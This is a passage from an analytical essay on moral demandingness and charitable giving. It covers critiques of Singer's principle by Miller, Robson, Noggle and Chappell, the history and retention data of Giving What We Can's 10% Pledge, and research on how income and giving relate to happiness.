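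Robson (2012), in *What We Owe the Global Poor*, makes that complaint and several others. One is that Miller relies too much on ordinary moral opinion, given that people once accepted slavery and that advertising has taught people to mistake wants for needs. Singer also appeals to ordinary judgements, but Robson points out that he needs only a few of them and uses those to argue against the rest. This seems a fair reason not to treat people's views about their own spending as settled, although it does not show that they are mistaken.

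Robson also imagines two parents worrying about how to save for their children's university fees when a starving man knocks at the door. They feed him, and afterwards the college fund seems less important. Robson thinks they should take the same attitude to starving people who never come to their door, since it is an accident that this man did. Miller would disagree, because he holds that he must ruin a $400 suit to save a toddler in front of him but need not send $400 to save children in a distant village. The example gives him little reason to change his mind, since the parents give the visitor only a meal and leave the college fund untouched.

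Robson is more persuasive when he asks what it means to call a goal worthwhile. The daughter's clothes are worth buying if nothing else is at stake. Miller concludes from this that her father may buy them even when the alternative is saving lives, but that conclusion requires comparing the two, which Miller does not do. He also omits this kind of comparison when he claims that donors may support opera or ballet because those causes are closer to their hearts. Robson says that a billionaire might love frogs and spend millions on research into their welfare, but that this affection would not make the choice as good as saving thousands of people from disease.

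Miller could reply that a person who weighed every goal against the lives that could be saved by giving it up would soon have no goals left, and that respect for others does not require anyone to "do violence to who one is". Slater answers that morality sometimes does require this. Miller accepts that Ronald Dworkin's character Louis, a gourmet, may spend whatever his refined palate needs. Slater's example is the billionaire Leona Helmsley, famous for her meanness. If she took pride in being a villain, kindness would have spoiled a life she identified with, and Miller's principle would have required nothing of her. Miller might deny that villainy is a worthwhile goal, but that would not resolve the problem with Louis.

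Slater also asks which life the giver's life should be compared with. Suppose Noah, who loves whisky, gives 10 percent of a modest income and could buy one more good bottle a month if he stopped. Compared with a life in which he gives nothing, his giving arguably makes his life worse, so the principle might allow him to stop. Sally grew up poor and never expected much, so she has formed few expensive goals. The principle therefore requires more of her than of someone raised in luxury, which seems to be a flaw.

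Robson prefers to repair Singer's strong principle. Among other changes, he would let people refuse to sacrifice anything of "overridingly high nonmoral value". Otherwise, he thinks, Oxford University might have to sell its old colleges and move into office blocks, and the Vatican might have to sell Michelangelo's *Pietà*. The colleges and the sculpture would survive a sale, so the main loss would be to people who could no longer study at or visit them. The exception would hardly help a woman who wants to keep $5,000 a year for a choir and a trip to see her friends.

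### Helping as one of life's central projects

Noggle argues that many attempts at moderation fail because they set a limit that a person can reach. Suppose Alice has already given as much as morality can require, and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. Under such a limit, she may walk on, and we would still have to call her beneficent. Brad Hooker, whose theory includes such a limit, admits that it can seem mean, but sees no other way to keep morality from demanding too much. Cullity suggests that Alice could save the child and subtract the cost of her ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle replies that some people have no future donation to reduce, such as a firefighter who has lost her health rescuing children from a burning bus.

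Giving extra weight to one's own interests, as Scheffler proposed, does not obviously work either. Noggle imagines someone who wants to spend $5,000 on guitar lessons, which matter to him a quarter as much as his eyesight. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that can cause blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the money could treat 2,500 people. To justify the lessons, he would have to count his own interests as 10,000 times as important as a stranger's. He could then refuse to spend a dollar on water to put out a fire about to destroy a stranger's $10,000 car.

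The multiplier depends heavily on how much it costs to help. GiveWell's figures put the cost of saving a life at roughly $5,000, so someone who thought the lessons a hundredth as important as staying alive would need a multiplier of about a hundred. That is much less absurd than ten thousand, but it would still permit him to let a stranger lose $90 to save himself $1.

Noggle's alternative comes from Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a fairly specific act, such as repaying a loan. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, but leaves her some freedom in how and when to pursue it. Noggle argues that other people's welfare must be one of her ultimate ends, not a trivial one like reading the back of a cereal box at breakfast. By ultimate ends he means projects so central to her life that she would not give them up merely to advance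 something else.

This rules out more than it may seem to. Noggle describes Amy, who says that touring Europe and restoring her 1967 Ford Mustang matter to her equally. She need not spend the same amount on each, but if she puts all her money into the tour, and then upgrades from hostels to grand hotels while the car rusts, we will stop believing her. If both projects mattered to her, she would travel more cheaply and save something for the car. Someone who cares about strangers' welfare in this way will pursue her other projects more frugally and favour charities that do the most good with the money they receive.

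Noggle defends the view as the best way to take seriously Thomas Nagel's remark that each of us is one person among others who are equally real. He thinks consequentialism requires a person to set aside her own point of view when she decides what to do, while egoism leaves out everyone else's. A duty to add others' welfare to her existing projects takes both into account.

He doesn't set an amount. A very poor person may owe little or nothing, while a rich person must give a great deal because her other projects are so well funded. For someone moderately affluent he suggests "something like the traditional tithe", which is also the minimum in MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord's very weak principle of sacrifice. This fits the woman on $40,000 quite well. She spends about $5,000 a year on her trip and choir and saves about $7,000, so a $4,000 gift would give helping others a similar share of her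 income.

Critics call imperfect duties too vague, and several say that a few small acts of kindness would fulfill them. Noggle answers that no exact number of articles makes a student serious about philosophy, but we can usually tell which students are. He also thinks vagueness is an advantage, because without a fixed limit nobody is ever finished with helping. Suppose Edmund wants to climb six mountains and has sacrificed a lot to climb three. If he sees a lost necklace in a shallow pond, and the reward would pay for another expedition, we expect him to wade in. Similarly, if a woman who has already given generously let a child drown to keep her clothes clean, she would show that she didn't really care about others.

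This explains why she must help at the pond without having to donate every time she can. Muddy clothes might cost her $100, while saving a life through charity costs thousands, so the pond is an exceptionally cheap chance to save a life. The explanation is less satisfactory if the rescue would cost her $5,000. The rescue would then be no better a use of money than a donation, and Noggle allows her to decline many donations, but most people would still expect her to save the child. Noggle could say that refusing a child in front of her reveals more indifference than not sending a cheque, but he would then have to explain why nearness matters, and Singer denied that it does.

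### A limit on effort

Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* limits how hard morality can require us to try, but not how much money or happiness it can require us to give up. Earlier satisficing theories required only a good enough outcome, and Ben Bradley pointed out that this could permit someone to step in and prevent a better one for no reason. Chappell avoids this problem by requiring people to do the best they can within a limit on willpower.

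An act is permissible if and only if no available alternative does more good while staying within a limit on willpower. That limit is the most willpower morality can require or the willpower the act itself takes, whichever is greater.

Suppose *X* is 5. The woman could do nothing, which takes no effort. She could set up a standing order for $4,000 a year to an effective charity, which takes 3 units of effort, or one for $12,000, which takes 8. Doing nothing is wrong, because the $4,000 order does more good and is within the limit. The $4,000 order is permissible, and the $12,000 order is supererogatory. But if she makes the 8-unit effort and gives the $12,000 to a charity that achieves very little, she acts wrongly, because the same effort could have done much more good. This principle would therefore be less lenient toward Miller's opera donors.

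Chappell uses two cases to argue that demands should be measured by willpower. In one, you could donate a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the other, you have arranged the same transfer while sleepwalking, and your dreams have helped you get used to the idea, so you need only refrain from cancelling it. You would give up the same amount in both cases, but the second seems less demanding. Exercise supports the same conclusion, since going to the gym can be hard for a lazy person even if it makes him better off.

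Chappell defines *X* as the effort a particular person would need to act with adequate concern for others. Generosity takes more effort for a selfish person, so his limit is higher, and his selfishness doesn't reduce what he is required to do. If he later becomes more caring, and acting decently takes a quarter of the effort it used to, his limit falls to a quarter as well. *X* therefore depends on a prior judgement about how much concern is adequate. Chappell takes that judgement from a separate theory of when people deserve blame, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether $4,000 shows adequate concern.

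Chappell thinks the most serious objection is that the theory leaves no room for personal projects. Practising for a concert takes willpower, and the woman could nearly always do more good with the same effort, so she would be acting wrongly whenever she made herself practise. He replies that each evening of practice belongs to a lifelong pattern, and that never putting any effort into her own projects might be extremely hard. If she would find that easy, he accepts that she ought to do it, since other people's lives matter more than hobbies.

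Chappell admits that the reply is not decisive. It protects the choir only as a concession to weakness, whereas Noggle and Miller protect it as part of a life worth having. The theory might also require her to set up a standing order for half her salary if this took little willpower, because she would soon get used to living on the rest. Chappell believes that she always has most reason to do as much good as possible, and he offers the limit as an account of when she would deserve blame. The theory therefore gives little support to the claim that Singer asks for too much money.

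### What one person would owe

The table applies each principle to the woman on $40,000. The sums for Singer's two principles depend on the same invented budget as before.

| Principle | What she may keep | Gift per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong principle | What she needs to go on earning, on Singer's reading | $25,000 or more |
| Strong principle with Robson's exception | The same, plus anything of overriding artistic or cultural value | No number, but probably about the same |
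| Moderate principle | Anything morally significant | About $6,000, or up to $11,000 if her trip and choir do not count |
| Moderate principle with Akova's extra rule | The same, except lavish pursuits she has cultivated | The same, since she has none |
| Equal share of the cost of ending extreme poverty | Everything beyond her share | At most about $888, if a billion people could pay |
| Murphy's principle as he words it | What she would have if everyone did as much good as possible | No number, but well above $888 |
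| Fair shares with Horton's repair | Whatever it would be too unfair to make her give up | No number |
| Principle of sympathy | What she needs to pursue her worthwhile goals | No number |
| Imperfect duty | Enough for her other central projects, pursued more frugally | No fixed number, but a tithe would be $4,000 |
| Willpower satisficing | Whatever would take too much willpower to give up | No number |

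## How did the demand become a pledge of 10 percent?

Religions asked people to give fixed shares of their money long before Singer wrote about famine. In *The Life You Can Save*, published in 2009 and revised in 2019, he compares several of their rules. The Jewish tithe is a tenth of income, and Protestants who accept the tithe cite Jesus's words in Matthew and Luke. Under Catholic natural-law teaching, people owe the poor more: whatever they have in superabundance. Muslims must pay zakat, which Singer puts at a fortieth of wealth each year. The rate varies with the type of asset, and Islamic scholars disagree about how much someone must own before owing zakat.

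Zakat and the tithe can differ greatly for the same person. The woman who earns $40,000 a year would owe a tithe of $4,000. If she had $20,000 in savings, her zakat would be a fortieth of that, or $500. She would need $160,000 in savings for the two to be equal.

Under either rule, a believer can work out what she owes without knowing how much suffering remains or what her money could do about it, but to apply Singer's strong principle she needs to know both. His argument therefore can't establish a fixed percentage without a further reason.

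### Singer's own percentages

When Singer wrote the 1972 essay, he and his wife were giving 10 percent of their income to Oxfam. He recommended that figure in *Practical Ethics*, at the end of the chapter on rich and poor in the 1993 edition. He returns there to the worry that a very strict standard puts people off, and concludes that in public we should advocate whichever figure leads affluent people to give the most. He had little evidence that his own standard had this effect beyond discussions with students and others, which made him think it might.

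Singer admits that any figure will be arbitrary. He suggests 10 percent because it is more than a token but not "beyond all but saints", and adds that it has the advantage of recalling the tithe. The tithe does not seem to have been essential to his case, since he left it out of *Rich and poor*, a briefing paper he adapted from the chapter in the same year. He argues that everyone in a rich country with an average income or more ought to give a tenth, except people with many dependants or other special needs, and that "we do wrong if we do less".

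Singer thinks a tenth is not only useful advice but the least that any reasonable ethical view would require. But by the strong principle, most people who give exactly a tenth are still doing wrong, because they could easily give more.

Singer's later figures are higher for the rich and lower for most other people. His *What Should a Billionaire Give-and What Should You?* proposed a sliding-scale tithe for the top 10 percent of earners. *How much to tithe?* (Jaquith 2007) reports Singer's rates as 10 percent for most of that group and 33 percent for the top 0.01 percent. In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer asks for roughly 5 percent from financially comfortable people. The scale in the 2019 edition starts at 1 percent for American taxpayers with incomes, after certain deductions, between $40,000 and $81,000, and rises to 50 percent for those with more than $53 million. He calculates that the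 better-off half of American taxpayers would give $618 billion a year at these rates.

The woman with $40,000 after tax probably falls in the lowest band. In 1993, if her income counted as average, Singer would have said she was doing wrong by giving less than a tenth. By 2019 he was publicly asking her for 1 percent, or about $500 a year.

Singer still believes that people ought to give much more than the rates he recommends. He chose the lower figures because he thinks they will raise more money, and he cites research by Shang and Croson on American public radio stations, whose callers gave more after hearing about other people's large gifts, though only within limits. When Bill Clinton called rates like Singer's unrealistic for the wealthy, Singer answered, much as he had in 1972, that customs largely determine what people find realistic. He pointed to a survey from 2000 in which Americans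 earning under $20,000 gave 4.6 percent of their income, a larger share than any other group earning up to $300,000. The survey is fair evidence that many people could give more than they do, but it doesn't show whether asking for 5 percent would raise more than asking for 10.

### The founding of Giving What We Can

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, also asked less of others than of himself. Inspired by Singer and others, he decided in 2009 to give away everything he earned above a modest income. According to Giving What We Can, many of his friends and colleagues wanted to make a similar commitment, so he and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, created the organisation for them. Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, a physician, launched it with them that November. It asked members to give a tenth of their income.

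The founding members included Singer himself, the philosopher Thomas Pogge, and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster.

Ord explained his reasons in the University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher’s ‘10% of future income’ charity pledge* (2015). He had come to believe that people have a duty to give and to choose the causes that do the most good. He said that giving to a charity twice as effective is essentially the same as giving twice as much, and that some charities do 1,000 times as much good with a donation as others. He concluded that anyone who took the pledge could save many lives.

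This reasoning makes a modest percentage look much better than it does in Singer's essay. If one charity does 100 times as much good per dollar as another, someone who gives it a tenth of her income does ten times as much good as someone who gives the other charity everything. But this comparison makes the pledge look too good, because it compares a careful donor with a careless one. Someone who already gives to the best charities she can find still does twice as much good by giving 20 percent as by giving 10.

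It also doesn't explain why the society settled on a tenth. Singer says the society drew on the familiar tithe. The pledge itself contains another reason, since members declare that they can live well enough on a smaller income. Ord was not claiming that a tenth is all anyone owes. The founders probably also expected, as Singer had in 1993, that far more people would agree to give a tenth than to live as Ord did.

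Under a flat tenth, the woman on $40,000 would give about ten times as much as under Singer's later scale, and someone with an income of $60 million would give a fifth as much. Singer's scale spreads the burden more evenly, because an extra dollar matters less to people with higher incomes. But a tenth is easier to remember and announce, which matters for an organisation that hopes its members' public promises will lead other people to give.

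### From fighting poverty to improving lives

In 2011, members of Giving What We Can pledged to give at least a tenth of what they earned, until they retired, to whichever organisations could most effectively use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014, Giving What We Can changed the purpose to helping people in those countries, "now and in the years to come". This made it clearer that members could count donations to programmes that save lives without reducing poverty, and to projects that take years to work. They could even count donations to efforts to prevent a global catastrophe, if they thought the benefit to people in developing countries alone made these efforts worthwhile.

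Around the end of 2014, the society removed the mention of developing countries from the pledge. Members have since promised to give wherever their money will do most "to improve the lives of others".

This second change was very controversial. Opponents feared that it would dilute what the society stood for and damage its credibility. Supporters wanted a pledge that people with different priorities could all make. They also thought it was a mistake to encourage a lifelong commitment to one cause, which goes against much of effective altruism, the movement built around the question of how to do the most good. Their second argument seems stronger, because a person who pledges at 25 may be giving for forty years and can't know at the start which problem will most need her money when she is 60.

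But the opponents were right that the meaning of the pledge would change. According to the University of Oxford (2022), the vast majority of donations in 2014 went to charities working on global health and development. The society has since broadened its focus to include animal welfare and the long-term future. Members are free to choose, so someone can now keep the pledge for life without giving anything to the global poor.

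The new wording also fits Singer's argument less closely, since a promise to improve lives covers gifts that make contented people happier as well as gifts that prevent something bad. In practice, the requirement to give where the money does the most good would rule out most gifts to contented people.

### Other pledges

The standard text has had blanks for the amount and the end date since 2020, and for the start date since 2022, so it can be used for several kinds of promise. The main one is the 10% Pledge, which lasts until retirement or for life.

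People who are unsure can take a Trial Pledge, which Giving What We Can defines in *A powerful community of effective givers* as a promise to give at least 1 percent of income for a set period. People with no significant income may take a pledge too, and Giving What We Can recommends that they give 1 percent of their spending money.

The Further Pledge is closer to what Ord chose for himself. Beth Barnes, a student who had taken the ordinary pledge by 2015, told the University of Oxford that she hoped to take the Further Pledge once she knew more about her career, and to give away everything above a basic income.

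Members can also extend the 10% Pledge to cover their wealth. Without this extension, an heir with $20 million and a salary of $30,000 would owe only $3,000 a year. At the rate Singer gives for zakat, the same heir would owe $500,000.

Nobody enforces any of these promises. Members do not have to report their gifts, and they can resign.

### How many people have pledged

The society began with 23 members, according to Giving What We Can's account of its fifteenth anniversary. After a year it had 64, and in July 2015 it passed 1,000. By mid-2026, Giving What We Can counted 11,028 people with a lifetime pledge and 1,533 with a current Trial Pledge. Another 5,364 had completed a trial.

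About 1,200 people a year took the 10% Pledge between 2020 and 2022, but only about 600 did in 2023. The number rose to about 900 in 2024 and, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy*, to about 1,100 in 2025. The organization hopes to eventually reach a million pledgers.

These totals count people who have made the promise, whether or not they gave anything last year.

### How many keep giving

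The best evidence on this comes from the society's own evaluations. The 2020–2022 evaluation concluded that average giving per pledger did not fall over time, because those who continued gave enough extra to make up for those who stopped. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) reversed that conclusion using more data and a different method.

Whitfield looked at people who pledged between 2013 and 2023 and worked out what share of them recorded any donation in each later year. This formula fits the results closely:

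share recording after *t* years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

In the first year *t* is 0, and 59 percent record a gift. The second term shrinks by nearly half every year, so the share falls to 44 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 29 percent after five. It levels off at about 28 percent. Adding up the shares over a 35-year pledge gives the equivalent of about ten years of giving per person. The later decades are a projection, because the data cover only ten years.

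Members who record no donations may still be keeping the pledge. Some keep it for years but hardly ever report their gifts, and others have no income for a time, so a tenth of their income is nothing. The formula can also overstate how many members keep the pledge, because it counts anyone who recorded a donation, even one far below a tenth of their income. Until recently, a member could also set up a recurring entry, stop giving and forget to cancel it, and the system would go on recording gifts she no longer made.

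Whitfield tried to find out whether members who recorded no donations were giving anyway. About 65 percent of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded nothing for that year. When the society surveyed a sample of them, only about a tenth answered, and 28 of those 48 said they had given. If the respondents were typical, the records would be missing almost $25 million. This seemed implausible, so the society wrote again to 50 nonrespondents and followed up with half of them on LinkedIn. Six reported how much they had given to highly effective charities in 2023, and all six said zero. Two more said they had given something but named no amount.

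From this Whitfield infers that only about 40 percent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (Later in the same appendix, Whitfield instead gives 40 percent as the share who did not.) Whitfield acknowledges that six people is a very small sample. Their answers are statistically compatible with up to 46 percent of the silent group having given, which would raise the total to about two thirds of all pledgers. But people who had kept their promise were probably more willing to answer, so 40 percent seems closer to the truth.

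It is harder to say whether the others have broken their pledge. Most who answered the second survey said they lacked income or meant to give in future. Whitfield suspects that people who had abandoned the pledge were less likely to reply.

In the newest evaluation, *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) reports that members drop out slightly faster than the previous estimate implied, but those who stay give more as time passes. The estimate of what an average pledger gives over a lifetime is still roughly $100,000.

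That is much less than the society once expected. In 2015 it predicted that its first 1,000 members would give more than £270 million over their lifetimes, or £270,000 each (then over $400,000). A few members with very large incomes may explain part of the difference, but if the society assumed that nearly everyone would keep giving, that would also have made its estimate far too high. Its present goal of a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year, or $3,000 each, is more cautious. The average pledger already gives about $3,000 a year, counting those who have stopped as giving nothing.

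### How much giving the pledge caused

Some members would have given the money anyway, so the society estimates its own effect by taking what a typical pledger gives and subtracting everything it cannot take credit for. Whitfield's figures for 2023 and 2024 are below, in 2024 dollars.

| Step | Amount per 10% Pledge |
|---|---|
| Average yearly gifts of a pledger who records any | $8,491 |
| Recorded gifts over 35 years, allowing for people who stop | $88,199 |
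| With an estimate of unrecorded gifts added | $100,600 |
| With later gifts discounted by 3.5 percent a year | $60,960 |
| Only the 77 percent that goes to highly effective charities | $47,192 |
| Only the 33 percent that Giving What We Can caused | $15,446 |

The last step is the most uncertain. The society surveys pledgers about what they gave and what they would have given if they had never come across it. Someone who gave $9,000 and thinks she would otherwise have given $6,000 attributes a third of her giving to the society. In one survey, respondents attributed about 55 percent of their donations to it. But pledgers who feel close to the society are probably more likely to reply, so Whitfield assumes that it influenced those who didn't reply only half as much. This lowers the estimate to 38 percent. If it influenced them a quarter as much, the estimate would be 29 percent.

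Whitfield admits to having no strong reason for choosing those fractions. The overall figure of 33 percent is an average of several surveys, weighted toward those that seemed most reliable. It also includes a separate survey of the largest donors, who attributed much less of their giving to the society.

A more serious problem would remain even if everyone answered the survey, because a person who pledged eight years ago has to guess what she would have given without the pledge. She may credit the pledge with generosity she would have shown anyway, or forget how little she gave before it. She may also want to please an organisation she admires. Whitfield mentions most of these difficulties and does not know whether they make the final estimate too high or too low. Comparing pledgers with similar people who had never heard of the society would help, but the surveys cover only people who had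 heard of it.

The society's figure includes only money that reaches highly effective charities. If a member would otherwise have given the same amount to an opera house, the society counts her whole donation as its own effect, although she has become no more generous. The estimate therefore combines two effects, persuading people to give more and persuading them to give to more effective charities. Ord's reasons for founding the society apply to both, but only the first is evidence of whether a 10 percent standard makes people more willing to make sacrifices.

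The society calculates its giving multiplier by taking the donations it caused, subtracting an estimate of what its staff could have contributed in other work, and dividing the rest by its spending. The estimated multiplier was 30 for 2020 to 2022 and 6 for 2023 and 2024. Whitfield puts it at 7 for 2025, when the society spent $2.3 million and caused about $16 million in donations. Most of the fall since the first evaluation came from costs growing faster than the number of pledges. If every uncertain assumption is set pessimistically, the society caused $11.6 million in donations in 2023 and 2024 and spent $3.9 million, but subtracting $7.9 million for its staff's other opportunities lowers the multiplier to 0.9. Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that all those assumptions are correct. An outside estimate, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, is higher, at around 13 for each additional dollar spent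 on promoting the pledge in 2025, though it too warns that it is hard to tell what pledgers would have given otherwise.

The pledge has probably raised far more for effective charities than it cost to promote, but a different percentage might raise even more. In 1993, Singer proposed advocating whatever standard leads people to give the most. By that test, a 5 percent pledge would be better than a 10 percent one if it attracted more than twice as many equally well-paid people who kept it equally long, and a 20 percent pledge would be better if it attracted more than half as many. The evaluations can't show which percentage would raise the most, because nearly all the pledge donations they credit to the society come from people who promised a tenth.

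Whitfield finds that people who move from a Trial Pledge to the 10% Pledge are much more likely to continue than the average pledger. This may be because starting with a smaller request helps people form the habit of giving. But people who disliked giving during the trial presumably never took the full pledge, and that alone could explain the difference. To find out, the society could invite randomly chosen groups to pledge different percentages and compare how much each group had given after several years.

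## Is giving 10 percent a small sacrifice?

Two of Giving What We Can's founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, later defended its 10 percent figure as a duty in *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), a book chapter written with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. The chapter's very weak principle of sacrifice is that "most middle-class members of affluent countries" have a moral duty to spend at least a tenth of their income on helping others effectively.

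The authors claim that giving a tenth is so small a sacrifice that the demandingness objection has no force at all against their principle, not merely that other reasons outweigh it. If they are right, someone who thinks Joe may keep both kidneys, and that Singer's strong principle is absurd, still has no excuse for giving less than a tenth. But this claim is hard to meet, because it would be false if giving a tenth were a real hardship, even if the lives saved fully justified it.

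### Who owes the tenth

Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, examines the chapter in detail and proposes an alternative. He explains that its authors use "middle class" to mean the better-off half of earners in a rich country. They exempt people with unusually high living costs, giving only one example, a disability that requires expensive ongoing care. The words "at least" leave open the possibility that some people owe more, but the authors don't argue that anyone does. They estimate that if half of all Americans followed the principle, donations would rise by $612 billion a year.

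The median American's personal income was about $38,000 in 2021, so the principle probably covers the woman who has $40,000 after tax. She would owe $4,000.

The authors measure the cost of giving as a loss of well-being or self-interest, and set aside the loss of freedom and of personal projects that troubled Williams. Leaving these out makes little difference in her case, because she spends about $6,000 a year on things she would hardly miss. She could pay the whole tenth from that and keep her choir, her trip and her savings.

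### Income and happiness

To estimate the size of the sacrifice, the authors treat giving away 10 percent of income as equivalent to earning 10 percent less. They conclude from survey data that this would lower the average American's happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Researchers disagree about how income affects happiness, particularly at high incomes. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed a survey of more than 450,000 Americans and found that day-to-day emotional well-being rose with household income only up to about $75,000 a year. If that were right, a household on $90,000 could give a tenth and feel no worse. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He used smartphone notifications to collect over a million reports of how people felt at the time, and well-being rose as steeply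 above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data with Barbara Mellers. Their joint paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), concludes that the flattening occurs only among the least happy fifth of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, above $100,000 this group gains nothing more from extra income, people in the middle keep gaining at the same rate, and the happiest gain faster. A 2024 paper, also called *Income and emotional well-being*, finds instead that everyone levels off at around $200,000. That result assumes that the trend changes at only one point, and the paper calls for more research before drawing definite conclusions.

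This dispute hardly affects someone on $40,000. All these studies find that people in her income range are happier, on average, when they have more money, so she should expect giving to make her somewhat less happy. Giving What We Can's *Can money buy happiness?* reports that doubling income is associated with a rise in happiness of less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. On a logarithmic scale, a 10 percent cut is about 15 percent of a halving, so it would lower her happiness by less than 0.3 points out of 100, or 0.03 out of ten. The chapter's estimate, though also very small, is more than three times as large, perhaps because income affects people's overall judgement of their lives more than it affects their moods.

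*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, gives a reason not to treat the sacrifice as zero. It finds that people's everyday feelings and life satisfaction both improve as national income rises. But it compares whole economies, so it can't show how much a donor's own gift will affect her well-being.

These estimates also rest on comparisons between different people. Someone who earns 10 percent less may have worse health or less education, and cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. A donor keeps her health, education and job, so giving could reduce her happiness by less than the surveys imply. But an average can also hide large losses for a few people. If nine people out of ten noticed no difference and the tenth became a full point less happy, the average loss would still be 0.1 points.

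### What the logarithm implies

Most of these studies find that happiness rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of income. If *y* is income and *b* measures how much money matters, then

happiness = *a* + *b* ln *y*

Someone who gives away a share *g* of her income keeps (1 − *g*)*y*, so she loses

*b* ln *y* − *b* ln((1 − *g*)*y*) = −*b* ln(1 − *g*)

Since ln 0.9 is about −0.105, anyone who gives a tenth of their income loses about 0.105*b*, whether they earn $40,000 or $4 million.

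If that loss is 0.1 points, *b* is about 0.95. On the same curve, someone who gave away half their income would lose 0.66 points. If the woman gave $25,000 of her $40,000, about what the strong principle requires on Singer's reading, she would lose 0.93 points. That seems far too small a loss for someone giving up her flat, her car, her dental care and her savings. Either Singer's demand is much milder than it sounds, or the curve is unreliable for income losses this large.

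MacAskill (2011), in a blog post also called *Giving isn't demanding*, argued that even giving half of one's salary would have very little effect on well-being and might increase it. He pointed out that someone on £20,000 who gave half would still be among the richest 8 percent of the world's people, after adjusting for prices. This is a good reason not to feel poor, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to lose half an income after arranging a life around all of it. The 2018 chapter defends a much smaller gift, which makes its estimate easier to believe.

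Using the logarithmic curve also means assuming that marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more dollar, halves whenever income doubles. If it falls faster, a richer person must give a larger share of income to make the same sacrifice as a poorer one. Suppose marginal utility is proportional to 1/*y*^*η*, where *y* is income and *η* is 1 in the logarithmic case. If *η* is 2, giving a share *g* reduces well-being by an amount proportional to *g*/((1 − *g*)*y*), so someone with twice the income must give a share that makes *g*/(1 − *g*) twice as large to make the same sacrifice.

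The table takes a gift of 10 percent from $40,000 and shows what would be an equal sacrifice for someone with $300,000 after tax.

| *η* | When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Equal sacrifice at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 percent | 3.7 percent, or $11,000 |
| 1 | 50 percent | 10 percent, or $30,000 |
| 1.5 | 35 percent | 24 percent, or $72,000 |
| 2 | 25 percent | 45 percent, or $136,000 |

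Giving a flat tenth is an equal sacrifice at every income only if *η* is 1, and the research on high incomes doesn't settle whether it is. If everyone's happiness levels off at $200,000, rich people should give much more than a tenth, because they could give everything above that amount and feel no worse. But if the happiest people gain happiness faster as their income rises above $100,000, as the joint paper suggests, giving a tenth could be a bigger sacrifice for them than for someone on $40,000.

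The surveys may not even show that marginal utility falls. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) points out that people's answers depend both on how happy they are and on how they turn their happiness into a number. If people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, reported happiness will flatten as income rises even if actual happiness doesn't. The paper proposes a test based on how long people take to answer.

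A simpler reason to think that marginal utility falls is that people usually buy food and shelter before gadgets, so the last dollar they spend tends to matter less than the first. This supports some version of the claim, but it doesn't favour one row of the table over another.

### Would a donor feel the loss more?

Aloyo objects that the chapter compares two people with different salaries, while a donor is one person who loses money she already had. Prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, holds that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A donor who regards giving as a burden may therefore feel worse, at least for a time, than someone who never earned the money.

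This is a fair criticism of the estimate, though Aloyo expects the effect to be small. Its size depends on when and how people give. A student who takes the pledge before her first salary never gets used to spending that tenth of her income, and someone who gives part of each pay rise never sees her spending money fall. The effect should be greatest for a middle-aged person whose rent and other commitments already use up her whole income.

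### Would giving make her happier?

The authors suggest that giving might make donors happier. In a 2008 experiment, Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people money and told them to spend it either on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on others were happier afterwards. Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the experiment with 133 people. They found no significant difference using the original analysis, but found one using a more direct measure of happiness. Their result gives some support to the original finding, though less than a clean replication would.

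Surveys find the same pattern much more widely. In a study of 136 countries, Aknin and colleagues (2013) found that people who spend money on others tend to be happier. In the United States, *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* finds that people who donate to charity are happier than those who don't at every income level, including below the poverty line.

Happier people may simply give more. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *If giving makes people happy authors ask why not give more* describes how Christian Smith and Hilary Davidson try to rule this out in their book *The Paradox of Generosity*. In their survey of almost 2,000 Americans, people who gave regularly were happier, but people who had done one-off acts, such as donating blood, were not. Smith and Davidson argue that if happiness made people generous, it should have made them more likely to do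 these things too. This is reasonable, but a third factor could still explain the pattern. For example, belonging to a church might make people happier and lead them to give every week without making them more likely to donate blood.

The surveys also provide little evidence about giving as much as a tenth of one's income. According to Science of Generosity's *Giving Makes Us Happy. So Why Do So Few Do It?*, at least 85 percent of Americans give less than 2 percent of their income, and slightly more than half of that group give nothing. Comparisons of donors with non-donors therefore mostly compare people who give a little with people who give nothing. Donors might get most of the pleasure from the first hundred dollars, while the cost keeps rising with every dollar they give.

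Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber ran an experiment with more at stake, and MindBlog (2020) reprints their summary. Each participant either triggered a €350 donation, enough to save one life in expectation, or received €100. Participants chose between two lotteries with different chances of saving a life, so Falk and Graeber could compare people who had made the same choice but got different results. Those who saved a life were happier at first than those who got the money, but less happy later. Falk and Graeber's explanation is that giving requires people to go without something else.

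Their participants gave up a windfall of €100, which is different from giving part of one's salary every year. Long-term donors may also get satisfaction from being the sort of person who gives. Aloyo knows of no study that measures the effects of giving 10 percent or more while accounting for the fact that the few people who do so already want to. Without such a study, it would be unwise to promise donors that giving 10 percent will make them happier. The case for the principle doesn't depend on that promise, since the estimated loss of 0.1 points assumes that giving brings the donor no pleasure.

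### What a tenth achieves

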